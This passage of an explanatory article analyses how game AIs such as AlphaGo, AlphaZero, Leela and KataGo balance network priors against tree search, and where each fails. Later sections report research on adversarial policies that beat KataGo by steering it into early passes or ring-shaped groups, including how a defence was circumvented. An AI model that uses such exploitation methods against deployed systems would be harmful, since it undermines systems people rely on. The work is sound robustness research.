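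The network's probability estimate is also less precise than it sounds. Its 57% success rate on top predictions doesn't measure its accuracy on moves it rated near zero, and the KGS players whose moves it predicted were not world champions. Lee played Move 78 in the fourth game even though the network had given it the same estimate.

The AlphaGo that faced Lee was first trained on human games, and its human-trained policy network would almost never have chosen Move 37 by itself. Search let AlphaGo choose a move to which that network gave a low probability when the evaluations favored it. Fan Hui credits Move 37 to AlphaGo's freedom from the tradition and teaching of human play, but that description better fits AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games.

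After 100,000 visits, a lead of one or two percentage points in value would be enough for AlphaGo's move 37 to overcome its low prior. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move must have had a very high value, but it would need one only in a short search. Bailey also asks whether AlphaGo would have played the move again. The program mixed the value network's estimates with the results of quick, partly random games, so evaluations could differ from run to run. One bad early evaluation can keep a low-prior move out of the search for a long time, so a rerun might well have produced a different move.

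Silver and colleagues show separately which moves the policy network, the value network, the quick simulated games and the full search favoured in a position from an informal game against Fan Hui. The same breakdown for Move 37 would show whether the value network rated the move highly immediately or only after the program had examined Lee's possible replies.

### Measuring the gap between policy and search

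Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, use the term "search gap" for the difference between the raw policy and the visit shares after search. Their simplest measure of it is the hit rate, the percentage of positions in which the search chooses the policy head's top move.

They measured it for several KataGo networks on four complete games. The table shows the results for the smaller network early in training and the larger one at the end.

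| Game | Small network, early | Large network, final |
|---|---|---|
| Classic professional game, 1846 | 61.0% | 64.1% |
| AlphaGo against Lee, game 2 | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| Professional title match, 2019 | 53.3% | 61.0% |
| Amateur game, 2020 | 58.5% | 61.2% |

Even with the best network, search changed the top move in more than a third of the positions. Many of these changes probably don't matter, because a position often has several moves of nearly equal value and a small difference can reorder them. The hit rate counts these changes the same as an important one like AlphaGo's Move 37.

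The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen ran KataGo on the position before Move 37 seven times at each of several visit counts. After an unsettled start, the divergence kept growing with more visits, so their choice of 100,000 visits for the other tests was a practical one. They then tested one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs. The divergence between search and network was smaller on average for the stronger network, but its largest values were more extreme.

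The direction of the divergence affects which positions stand out. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen use KL(P, *y*), where P is the prior and *y* the visit shares, which is also the direction in the penalty that tree search applies. Each move counts in proportion to its prior, so a move with almost no prior adds almost nothing. Suppose that a position has two candidate moves and the search gives 90% of its visits to the less likely one:

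| Prior of the move the search prefers | KL(P, *y*) | KL(*y*, P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.0001 | 2.30 | 7.96 |

Making the move a thousand times less likely raises the first number by less than a third but more than quadruples the second. KL(*y*, P), or simply the final visit share divided by the prior, is therefore a better measure for finding moves like Move 37 in thousands of games.

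### Slack moves and the chance of winning

AlphaGo also became known for slack moves, which it often played when well ahead and which gave away points for no visible reason. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that people first took these for mistakes and later realized that the network does not favor efficient moves once it has secured the win.

AlphaGo could give up points while ahead because its search maximized the chance of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by forty. Suppose the program leads by ten points and can either keep the whole lead and win 99.0% of the time, or give up three points to close off the last complicated area and win 99.2% of the time. It takes the second option. If both options win 99.2% of the time, it has no reason to prefer either, and tiny errors in its estimates determine the choice. The same thing happens when it is hopelessly behind, because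 every move loses.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen estimate that engines start playing like this when their winning chance reaches roughly 98%. Their example is an online game in which White was probably copying an engine's moves. White played almost perfectly until move 86, when the winning chance reached 98%. After that, White's moves became less precise, but the winning chance stayed the same.

A player can have a positive expected score but a low chance of winning. If a player has a 70% chance of losing by 2 points and a 30% chance of winning by 30, the expected score is a win by 7.6 points. A program that maximized expected score would take that gamble over a certain win by 5, but a player trying to win the match would not.

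Winning chance also confuses people who study their games with an engine. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a one-point mistake might lower it by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 near the end. In a game where Black starts with a large handicap, Black's lead can shrink steadily while the winning chance stays above 90%, until the winning chance suddenly collapses. The last small mistake looks like the cause, although it was only one of many.

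KataGo changed the objective. Wu's paper adds a term for the score to the usual value of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

*k* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*)

Here *x* is the final lead in points, *x*₀ is the lead the network expects when the search begins, *b* is the width of the board, and *k* sets how much the score matters. With *k* = 0.5 on a full-sized board, a move that gives away three points loses about 0.05, while raising the winning chance from 99.0% to 99.2% gains only 0.004, so KataGo would keep the points. The arctangent flattens out far from *x*₀, so KataGo has less reason to try for an unlikely but enormous win.

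The drawback is that KataGo no longer maximizes only its chance of winning. With these numbers, three points are worth as much as 2.5 percentage points of winning chance, so in a close game KataGo may accept a slightly higher risk of losing to win by more.

Slack moves, which give up points, are the clearest case in Go of a program pursuing its stated goal literally. The program achieved the objective its programmers set, which was to win. Human players also want to win, but they keep a margin in case they make a mistake later, and they consider wasting points bad play. The program's objective included neither of these concerns.

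Slack moves in winning positions did little harm as long as the value estimates were right. If the value head overrated the position, the program would need the points it had given away. The policy head also learns to play slack moves, so a program trained this way still plays them without search.

Chess needs a slightly different objective from Go because games can end in draws. Silver and colleagues note in their AlphaZero paper that AlphaGo Zero maximized the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero maximizes the expected result, counting a draw as halfway between a win and a loss. A program that counted only wins would choose a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing over a certain draw.

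### AlphaZero's sacrifices

AlphaZero's strange moves in chess are mostly sacrifices. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver describes a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth. Stockfish's evaluation had Stockfish winning easily, while AlphaZero's evaluation favoured AlphaZero. According to an interview in Communications of the ACM, AlphaZero regularly makes such sacrifices for a long-term edge.

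Long-term sacrifices differ from the Greek gift, which gains an advantage within a few moves, so a search that follows the line far enough finds it. In a long-term sacrifice, the program may still be behind in material at the end of every line it examines, so it has to rely on the value head's judgement of those positions. Search can compare them and rule out lines that lose at once, but it can't confirm that the compensation is real.

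At the time, Stockfish instead evaluated positions by adding up features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with carefully tuned weights. It examined about 70 million positions per second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero, but still relied on this evaluation at the end of each line. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games in their match, which suggests that its value head usually judged such positions better.

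AlphaZero also surprised strong players by often pushing its rook's pawn all the way to h6 to restrict the opponent's king after it had castled on the king's side. Chess masters called this the "march of the rook's pawn", according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

These sacrifices were unexpected by the standards of human players and Stockfish, but AlphaZero's policy head may already have learned in training to give many of them a high prior. Running the policy head alone on the positions just before the sacrifices would show whether it had, but these accounts report only what the whole program played.

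### Checking whether the strange moves were good

Hassabis points out in the Barbican exhibition that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it also works. AlphaGo won the game, but this is weak evidence that Move 37 worked, because a much stronger player can win despite a bad move.

KataGo, a later and stronger program, provides better evidence. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), it would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned from self-play and did not copy AlphaGo, so its agreement is some evidence for the move, although programs with similar training could share an error. Playing hundreds of games from that position, half with Move 37 and half with the best alternative, would be a more direct test.

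Other odd moves have had a more mixed reception. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) wrote that an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game after a close finish. People remember Move 37 partly because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence of how often moves that look wrong are right.

Professionals have also adopted many of the programs' ideas. Silver says human players now study the corner patterns AlphaGo Zero invented and use them in top-level competition. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe current play as a blend of human and AI styles, but add that engines still reject many moves that seem obvious to people.

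A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, cited by Dharna and colleagues, used a superhuman Go program to grade about 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became associated with better play.

A Go program did the grading in that study, so a professional who memorized engine openings would score well without understanding them. Adoption has a similar weakness as evidence, since players may copy a move because a strong program plays it. Still, professionals lose games and prize money if the copied moves don't work for them, so patterns that have stayed in use for years are probably at least sound.

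Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn the ideas behind such moves. According to Lichess's summary, they first found directions in AlphaZero's activations that correspond to familiar chess concepts, such as open files and space. They then looked for new concepts in positions where the current AlphaZero chose a different move from an older version rated 75 points lower. They kept concepts that another network could learn and that were rare in human games, and built puzzles around them.

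Four top grandmasters solved some of these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. Some of the improvement may be due to chance or practice, because there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without the lessons. Answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves, so the experiment shows that grandmasters can learn to predict those moves, but it is weaker evidence that they would win more games.

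An engine gives a move without explaining it, and finding the reason is still difficult. Press and Golubev asked language models to name a feature that would be present after an engine's best chess move and absent after a weaker one, then tested the feature on new positions. One model named a feature that required only that both sides had a queen and a rook. Each feature's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of positions. When the models answered directly, their average scores ranged from 3% to 17%.

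The researchers' own method, in which a model first builds a library of features that occur more often in winning positions, raised the best average to 30%. Fifteen titled players preferred its explanations about 60% of the time, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no preference. Even a good score would not mean that the feature was the engine's actual reason for the move.

### Unexpected compared with what

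Silver recalls that over 40 days of self-play AlphaGo Zero discovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. AlphaZero likewise found the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself. A self-play network can therefore give high priors both to many ordinary human moves and to moves that no human had considered.

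The raw policy may match the search even on those unfamiliar moves, because the policy head has already learned them from earlier searches. To find positions where two networks disagreed, Schut and colleagues had to compare the current version with an older one, which was only 75 Elo points weaker and would be expected to score 39% against it. In those positions, the newer version normally chose a move that the older one rejected.

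What surprises human players also changes over time. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that one of White's early moves is not a misprint, and Silver says that players now regard Move 37's shoulder hit as reasonable. A network trained on recent human games might give Move 37 a much higher prior than AlphaGo's network did, even though the position and the quality of the move are the same.

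The one-in-10,000 figure is the probability that a model of how people played on KGS before 2016 gave to Move 37. AI Sensei reports what KataGo would play, but not the prior probability its policy head gave the move. Running the position at one visit, which uses the network without search, would show how much finding Move 37 still depends on search. The test should include a network trained on games from before AlphaGo, one trained on recent human games, and early and late KataGo networks.

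## Blind spots of the network playing without search

The raw policies of Leela and KataGo both have blind spots that search largely removes. A long search can select a move that the policy head had almost ruled out, but more often the raw policy misses a win that a short search finds. If a player repeatedly misjudges the same type of position, an opponent who knows this can steer games toward such positions.

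### Winning moves that disappear in the last layers

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests Leela's T82 network layer by layer and also finds "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The search for them used the filters that Jenner and colleagues had applied to the Lichess puzzles. It also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could follow the winning line if someone else started it.

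The search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with the 23,601 that the network solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solver gives up material during the winning line. The right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In most of the forgotten puzzles, the network loses the right move at the very end. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention part in 63.4% of these puzzles, so the last feed-forward part displaces it in those cases.

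Some of these solutions could be accidents, because the middle layers tend to favour checks and will sometimes rank the right move first without looking ahead. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiments on learned look-ahead and got similar results for forgotten and solved puzzles. They then took the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move still ranked first one layer before the end, and cut two attention entries that carry information about the solver's next move back to the first. The right move lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut other strong entries in the same heads. Information can also travel by other routes, so 32.2% probably understates the role of look-ahead. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining solutions were lucky results of a preference for forcing moves.

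### Steering the network away from safe play

The quiet replacements suggested that the last layers favour safe moves. To test this, the researchers used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and the threats each side is making. They calculated how much each layer's favoured moves would change each term in 10,000 positions from games between engines. The early and middle layers leaned toward attacking the opponent, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

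They then changed this preference directly. They used the same kind of engine positions to compute a direction in the network's activations that makes it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it on every square just before the last layer. The share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Random directions helped much less.

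With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. It had no discarded solution to recover in those puzzles, so part of the gain must come from making the network more aggressive overall. That helps in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice or a check, but it may not help in ordinary games.

The last layer is also too useful to remove. A player that stops one layer early is rated 598 points below the full network, and its top move is right on only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves.

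### How search recovers the forgotten puzzles

The policy head learns from searches rather than from puzzle solutions, so it might have learned the quiet moves from those searches. Researchers tested this by running Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had generated the network's training data. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, which had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Without search, the network gives that move a median probability of only 15.9%. The policy head would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training, so they most likely never did.

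Search succeeds because the value head evaluates the position after the right move much better than the policy head evaluates the move. Before the move, the value head also misses the win, giving the solver only a 21.6% chance of winning on average, but this rises to 75.6% after the move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move higher than the one after the move the policy head picks.

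The table shows how often Leela plays the right first move in the forgotten puzzles with different amounts of search. In the last column, Leela uses the same value head but takes the priors from one layer earlier.

| Visits | Normal priors | Priors from one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
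| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first row shows zero because the researchers selected puzzles that the raw policy gets wrong. The network solves more than half of them with eight visits and nearly all with 2,048.

With the normal priors, the search needs more visits because it first tries the right move later. Suppose a position has only two candidate moves. The quiet one leads to an even position, worth 0, and the right one to a position worth 0.6. The search uses the usual formula with *c* = 2 and scores an unvisited move as −0.2. If the right move has a prior of 0.26, about the median one layer before the end, the search first tries it on the fourth visit, and the move has the most visits after seven. With a prior of 0.16, about the median in the final output, the search first tries it on the eighth visit, and the move takes the lead only after 19. With a prior of 0.01, it would take the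 lead after about 520.

The delay matters most when the program has little time or searches many positions at once. It also affects positions further down the tree, where the policy head's priors again guide the search and each position gets only a small share of the visits.

### Getting KataGo to pass too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. KataGo's training used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were designed for computers. They skip this step and treat every stone left on the board as alive. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so a player who controls most of the board still has to capture the stray enemy stones inside it before passing.

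Wang and colleagues found that KataGo without search often fails to do this. They trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular player rather than to play well in general. It started from random weights and learned by playing against KataGo networks whose own weights stayed fixed. The first was from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and stronger ones replaced it as the adversary improved. During search, the adversary used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies.

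The finished adversary, playing with 600 visits per move, won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, though it loses to human amateurs. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. In the game that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the large area that contains the stray stones.

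A person counting these games in the usual way would remove the stray stones and say that KataGo had won. This makes the result less alarming as evidence about KataGo's understanding of Go, but KataGo still failed at the task it had trained on. Wang and colleagues also configured it to play by the same rules, so it had the correct scoring rules for these games.

In principle, a search can easily detect this mistake. If it tries a pass and then a pass by the opponent, the game is over and the rules give the result, so the value head's estimate is no longer needed. But a search with only a few visits to spread over all the moves may not reach that position.

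When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the win rate of an adversary that still assumed it played straight from its policy head dropped to 15%. Another version of the adversary ran KataGo's full 8-visit search to predict each reply and won 88% of games, though its own search took about eight times as much computation. The short search therefore changed KataGo's replies enough to mislead an adversary that relied on the raw policy, but an adversary that could model the search could still exploit the weakness.

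A simple rule stops the attack by keeping KataGo from losing through an early pass. Wang and colleagues allowed KataGo to pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory that the opponent could not take even if KataGo passed for the rest of the game. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one when neither searched, and 461 when each used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong, though these scores suggest that the rule weakens KataGo by roughly 30 Elo points. When they trained a new adversary against the protected version, the adversary found a different attack, which also works against long searches.

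According to Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues provoked errors in short searches by adding two carefully chosen moves to the board. KataGo then played badly with fewer than 50 visits, even though with 800 visits it estimated nearly the same winning chances as before. Wang and colleagues object that no real opponent can do this. KataGo's input includes the preceding moves, so the altered position implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move.

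### Perfect play with search in small games

In chess and Go, nobody knows the correct value of most positions. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a computer to calculate the correct value of every position, so researchers can check all of a network's predictions.

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and played it against a perfect opponent. With search, AlphaZero soon played perfectly, drawing every game. When Grupen turned off search and let the policy network choose the moves, it did considerably worse. Grupen argues that search acts as a "crutch" during training. Search plays well by averaging many imperfect predictions, and it steers the training games away from large parts of the game, so the network never learns to handle them.

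Part of the drop comes from how Grupen ran the test, because without search the program sampled its moves from the policy head's probabilities. If a policy gives 5% to losing moves on each of four turns, it will make a losing move in about 19% of games, even if its top choice is always right. Having the program always play its top move would show how much of the drop comes from the network itself.

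The value head has blind spots too. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaZero's value estimate for every legal tic-tac-toe position with the true result. The squared error is 4 when the network is certain of a loss in a won position. Most estimates were reasonable, but a noticeable group of positions had errors above 3.5. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had seldom or never visited in training.

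In some positions, the policy head picks a winning move while the value head predicts a loss. This can happen because the training formula has a separate term for each head and no term that makes them agree. Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement by turning the value head's estimates into move probabilities and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these and the policy. Each move's probability is e^*v*, where *v* is the value of the position after the move, divided by the sum of e^*v* over all moves.

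This measure overstates the disagreement. Suppose a position has five legal moves, one winning and four drawing, and the value head evaluates all five correctly. The formula gives the winning move only 2.72 / (2.72 + 4), or 40%, because values between −1 and 1 cannot produce lopsided probabilities. A policy head that puts all its probability on the winning move is also correct, but the divergence is 0.9. For comparison, Grupen and colleagues report averages of 1.41 for hard positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and 0.98 in Connect Four. Individual positions where the heads contradict each other are better evidence of disagreement.

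Grupen and colleagues also changed the training to reduce these errors. Their program picks its move on some turns of the training games by looking one move ahead with the value head instead of using search. They also add a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position to the training data, choosing the copy whose value differs most from the estimate for the original. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the new training cut the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. It also made the policy network much stronger without search, though still not perfect. In the larger games, the value errors roughly halved, but the researchers had selected the test positions because AlphaZero misjudged them, which favours any network trained differently.

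### Counting errors in solved chess endings

Databases called tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, so they can show exactly where Leela goes wrong. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque (2021) ran Leela on endings with three and four pieces, keeping only the positions where the choice of move affects the result. Leela made a mistake if its move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win counted as correct.

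The table gives the number of mistakes a well-trained network makes in the six four-piece endings. Each side has a king and the piece named.

| Ending | Positions | Policy head | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
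| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

The raw policy makes 47,581 mistakes in about 20.6 million positions, or 0.23%. Search with 1,600 visits removes more than 99.8% of these mistakes, leaving 89.

Haque also tested a weak network from early in Leela's training. In the pawn-against-pawn ending, it made 474,896 mistakes without search and 19,066 with 1,600 visits, so it needed all 1,600 visits to do about as well as the strong network did without search. In the pawn-against-rook ending, 1,600 visits weren't enough, and it still made 35,549 mistakes.

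Haque sorted positions by how many moves away the win or loss is with perfect play. The fewer positions there are at a given distance, the larger the share the raw policy gets wrong, even close to checkmate, where calculation should be easy. With a 400-visit search in the queen-against-rook ending, the only mistakes left are in positions where the result is far away. This suggests that the raw policy is weak in unfamiliar positions and search is weak in long lines. But Haque counted positions in the tablebase, not how often they came up in Leela's training games, so the link to training is indirect.

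In a typical case where search corrects the network's choice, the policy head assigns a probability of 10.7% to a queen move that draws and 9.7% to one that wins. The value head rates the position after the drawing move at 0.01 and the position after the winning move at 0.35, so a few search visits are enough to switch the choice to the winning move.

Search also replaces a few correct moves with worse ones. In one position, the policy head gives a slightly higher probability to a winning king move than to one that only draws, but the value head rates the position after the drawing move slightly higher. The search plays the drawing move after 400 visits and the winning move after 800. In another position, the policy head gives the winning pawn move a probability of 35.6%, but the search still chooses a drawing king move after 1,600 visits. Haque concludes that search does worse than the raw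 policy when the value head is consistently wrong about the positions that follow a move.

### Habits from typical positions

The errors in chess, Go and tic-tac-toe plausibly share a cause. Training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the average error over all the positions in the training games. Suppose the network represents a thousand of those positions almost identically, and a certain sacrifice wins in 20 of them. If the network can't distinguish those 20 from the rest, the best it can do is to give the sacrifice a probability of 2% in all thousand. Its top move is then right 980 times and misses a win 20 times. A search can play the sacrifice and evaluate the positions that follow, so it doesn't have to recognize the 20 positions in advance.

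KataGo's early passes probably have a similar cause. In self-play, the opponent is the same network, and nothing pushes it to scatter stones in lost areas and wait for a pass, so KataGo would have had few chances to learn that passing with a comfortable lead can lose the game.

The forgotten puzzles don't fully fit this account. In at least some of them, the network had identified the special position by looking ahead, but the last layer still gave more weight to playing safe. Safe play is useful in most games, and training rewards it so often that it can outweigh the right answer in the rare positions where the two conflict. The study did not establish exactly how the network implements this preference. Its causal tests covered only one network, although forgotten puzzles also appeared in others.

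Grupen and colleagues tested most directly whether unfamiliarity causes these errors. They trained another AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe games that started from random legal positions, so that training covered the whole game many times over, and its largest value errors almost disappeared. This can't work in chess or Go, where training can only ever cover a tiny fraction of the positions.

Blind spots like these have little effect on a program's rating because the positions are rare. The forgotten puzzles make up only about 1% of the Lichess collection. But an adversary can steer every game into the same kind of position. This is how KataGo's policy, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player, loses 99.9% of its games to a program that amateurs beat.

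Search makes up for the policy head's biases only if the value head doesn't share them, and both heads learn from the same games. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, search with the training settings failed to favour the move that Stockfish confirms is winning. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits.

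## Blind spots that remain when the network searches

Tree search can still go wrong if the value head misjudges most of the positions it evaluates, if the position that matters lies behind a move with a tiny prior, or if the search compares so many estimates that the highest is probably an overestimate. One adversary exploits such errors well enough to beat KataGo in most games, even when KataGo uses ten million visits per move.

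### An error that a whole line shares

In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, a long search switched to C because C's value of 0.60 was higher than A's 0.50 and B's 0.52. If C is really worth only 0.30, and the value head overrates every position after it by 0.30, the search receives the same numbers and divides its visits in the same way.

| Visits | C's share | Move played | True value of that move |
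|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.05 | A | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | A | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | C | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | C | 0.30 |

The raw policy falls only 0.02 short of choosing the best move, B. The long search falls 0.22 short, and extra visits only increase C's share of the total.

The search does this much damage only if the value head also overrates positions further along the lines being explored. If it overrated only the position directly after C and judged later ones correctly, the first visit to C would return 0.60 and every later one 0.30. C's average would drop to 0.45 after two visits, below both A and B.

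Errors of the first kind are plausible because one set of weights judges every position, and positions a few moves apart look much alike. Grupen and colleagues found many of these errors by having AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself in which it always chose the move its search rated lowest. They collected more than 10,000 endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four that the value head badly misjudged. In the 4×4 game, three separately trained networks all misjudged the same positions, which suggests that the errors come from the way AlphaZero trains rather than from chance in one run.

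### A refutation that the search reaches too late

A search can also fail when the value head is right. Suppose C is worth 0.60 after every reply except one, and 0.30 after that one. The search will correct its estimate once it has tried the refuting reply often enough, but how soon that happens depends on the reply's prior. The table assumes *c* = 2 and scores an untried move as a certain loss, as AlphaZero does.

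| Prior of the refuting reply | Visits to C before the first try | Further visits before C's average falls below B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 580 | 210 |
| 0.001 | 42,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4,000,000 | 1,500,000 |

A search of 10,000 visits gives about 8,000 of them to C. That is enough to find the refutation if its prior is 0.01, but not if it is 0.001. The last column is large because C's average still includes all the visits from before the search found the refutation.

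Wang and colleagues describe how KataGo scores an untried move slightly below the average for the position it starts from, instead of as a loss. With a reduction of 0.1, the 42,000 visits in the table drop to about 4,300. The delay still grows quickly as the move's prior falls.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied a version of this problem before programs had policy heads. Their 2010 paper, *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, examined "shallow traps", positions from which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. It compared minimax search, the standard method in chess programs, with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search without priors. Minimax values a position by the opponent's best reply, while UCT averages over the replies it has tried.

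Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one of which wins while the others leave the game even. After trying each reply once, minimax values the position at 0, but UCT's average is still 0.48. UCT has to visit the winning reply many more times before the average falls close to 0.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that shallow traps are unlikely in Go but surprisingly common in chess, even in games between grandmasters. UCT could not identify them and spent much of its time exploring lines far deeper than necessary. A companion paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), reports that UCT played chess poorly compared with a shallow minimax search, even with a good evaluation function. This suggests the difficulty came from the structure of chess as well as from poor evaluations.

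AlphaZero, whose tree search also averages, later beat a minimax program at chess. Its policy head is a plausible reason, since a high prior on a refuting reply sends the search there almost immediately. This protection depends on the prior, however, and the forgotten puzzles show that Leela's policy head sometimes gives a low prior to a winning sacrifice.

In some games, searching further can make the chosen move worse on average, an effect that game theorists first analysed in the 1980s. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructs a family of artificial games, modelled on properties of chess, in which UCT-style search has this problem under a wide range of conditions. This does not show that the effect is common in real games, and KataGo and Leela both get much stronger with more visits over the range that researchers have measured.

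### Move 78

AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol. Lee, playing White, was behind when he placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board at move 78. AlphaGo's policy network had given the move a probability of about one in 10,000, the same as it gave AlphaGo's own Move 37. AlphaGo resigned about a hundred moves later.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. He said the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate did not collapse until around move 87.

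The low prior probably explains why AlphaGo had not prepared for the move, but not why its estimate of its winning chances stayed high for the next eight moves. Once Lee had played the move, its prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could spend its full search on the new position. So either the value network misjudged the positions that followed, or the search gave too few visits to Lee's best continuations. AlphaGo's search records for those moves would show which.

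Hassabis's account also implies that AlphaGo had a good reply at move 79, and therefore that Lee's move did not force a win. AlphaGo's network and search both missed that reply.

### The best of many noisy estimates

Errors in the network's estimates cause problems even when they are random and the search examines every move. Suppose several moves have the same true value, and each estimate contains an independent error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The program picks the move with the highest estimate, which has the largest positive error. On average, that error is 0.85 standard deviations among three moves, 1.87 among 20 and 2.51 among 100. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the program overrates its chosen move by about 0.04, 0.09 and 0.13, respectively.

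Choosing an overestimated move does no harm if all the moves are equally good, but it does when errors are larger for some moves than for others. Suppose that a familiar move is worth 0.50 and the value head estimates this exactly. The position also has 20 unfamiliar moves worth 0.45 each, with typical errors of 0.05. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar moves will be about 0.54, so the program usually plays that move and loses 0.05. With 100 unfamiliar moves, the highest estimate rises to about 0.58. It is realistic to assume larger errors for unfamiliar moves, since AlphaZero's value errors in tic-tac-toe were largest in the positions it had seldom visited.

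Leela's "valuehead" mode should be especially prone to choosing overestimated moves, because it has only one estimate for each move. It still beat the policy head for every network in the earlier comparison, so in ordinary chess, evaluating the resulting positions evidently helps more than these errors hurt.

Tree search reduces the problem by averaging. If each move's estimate is the average of 100 evaluations with independent errors, the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the best of 20 equal moves looks only 0.009 too good. But errors about related positions are not independent. If σ is the standard deviation of one error and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of an average of *m* evaluations is

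σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*)

With ρ = 0.25 and σ = 0.05, this is about 0.025 for both 100 evaluations and a million, because averaging removes only the part of the error that the positions don't share. Shared error is the kind that led the long search to C.

Searching deeper also reduces the shared part of the error, as long as positions become easier to judge later in the game. At the end of the game, the rules give the exact result. The opponent's turns help too, because the search then picks moves that look good for the opponent, and the errors this favours bring the estimate back down. In a short search, the prior is a further safeguard, and the program in the example still plays A after 100 visits.

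### The ring-shaped group

The cyclic attack on KataGo uses a type of position where none of this is enough. In Go, the liberties of a connected group of stones are the empty points that touch it. Players count liberties to work out whether a surrounded group can capture its attackers before they capture it.

Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, which stopped the attack on its raw policy, and then trained a new adversary against the protected version. The adversary trained first against an early KataGo network without search, then against stronger networks and longer searches, up to 131,072 visits per move. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% as much as KataGo's own training. The adversary wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

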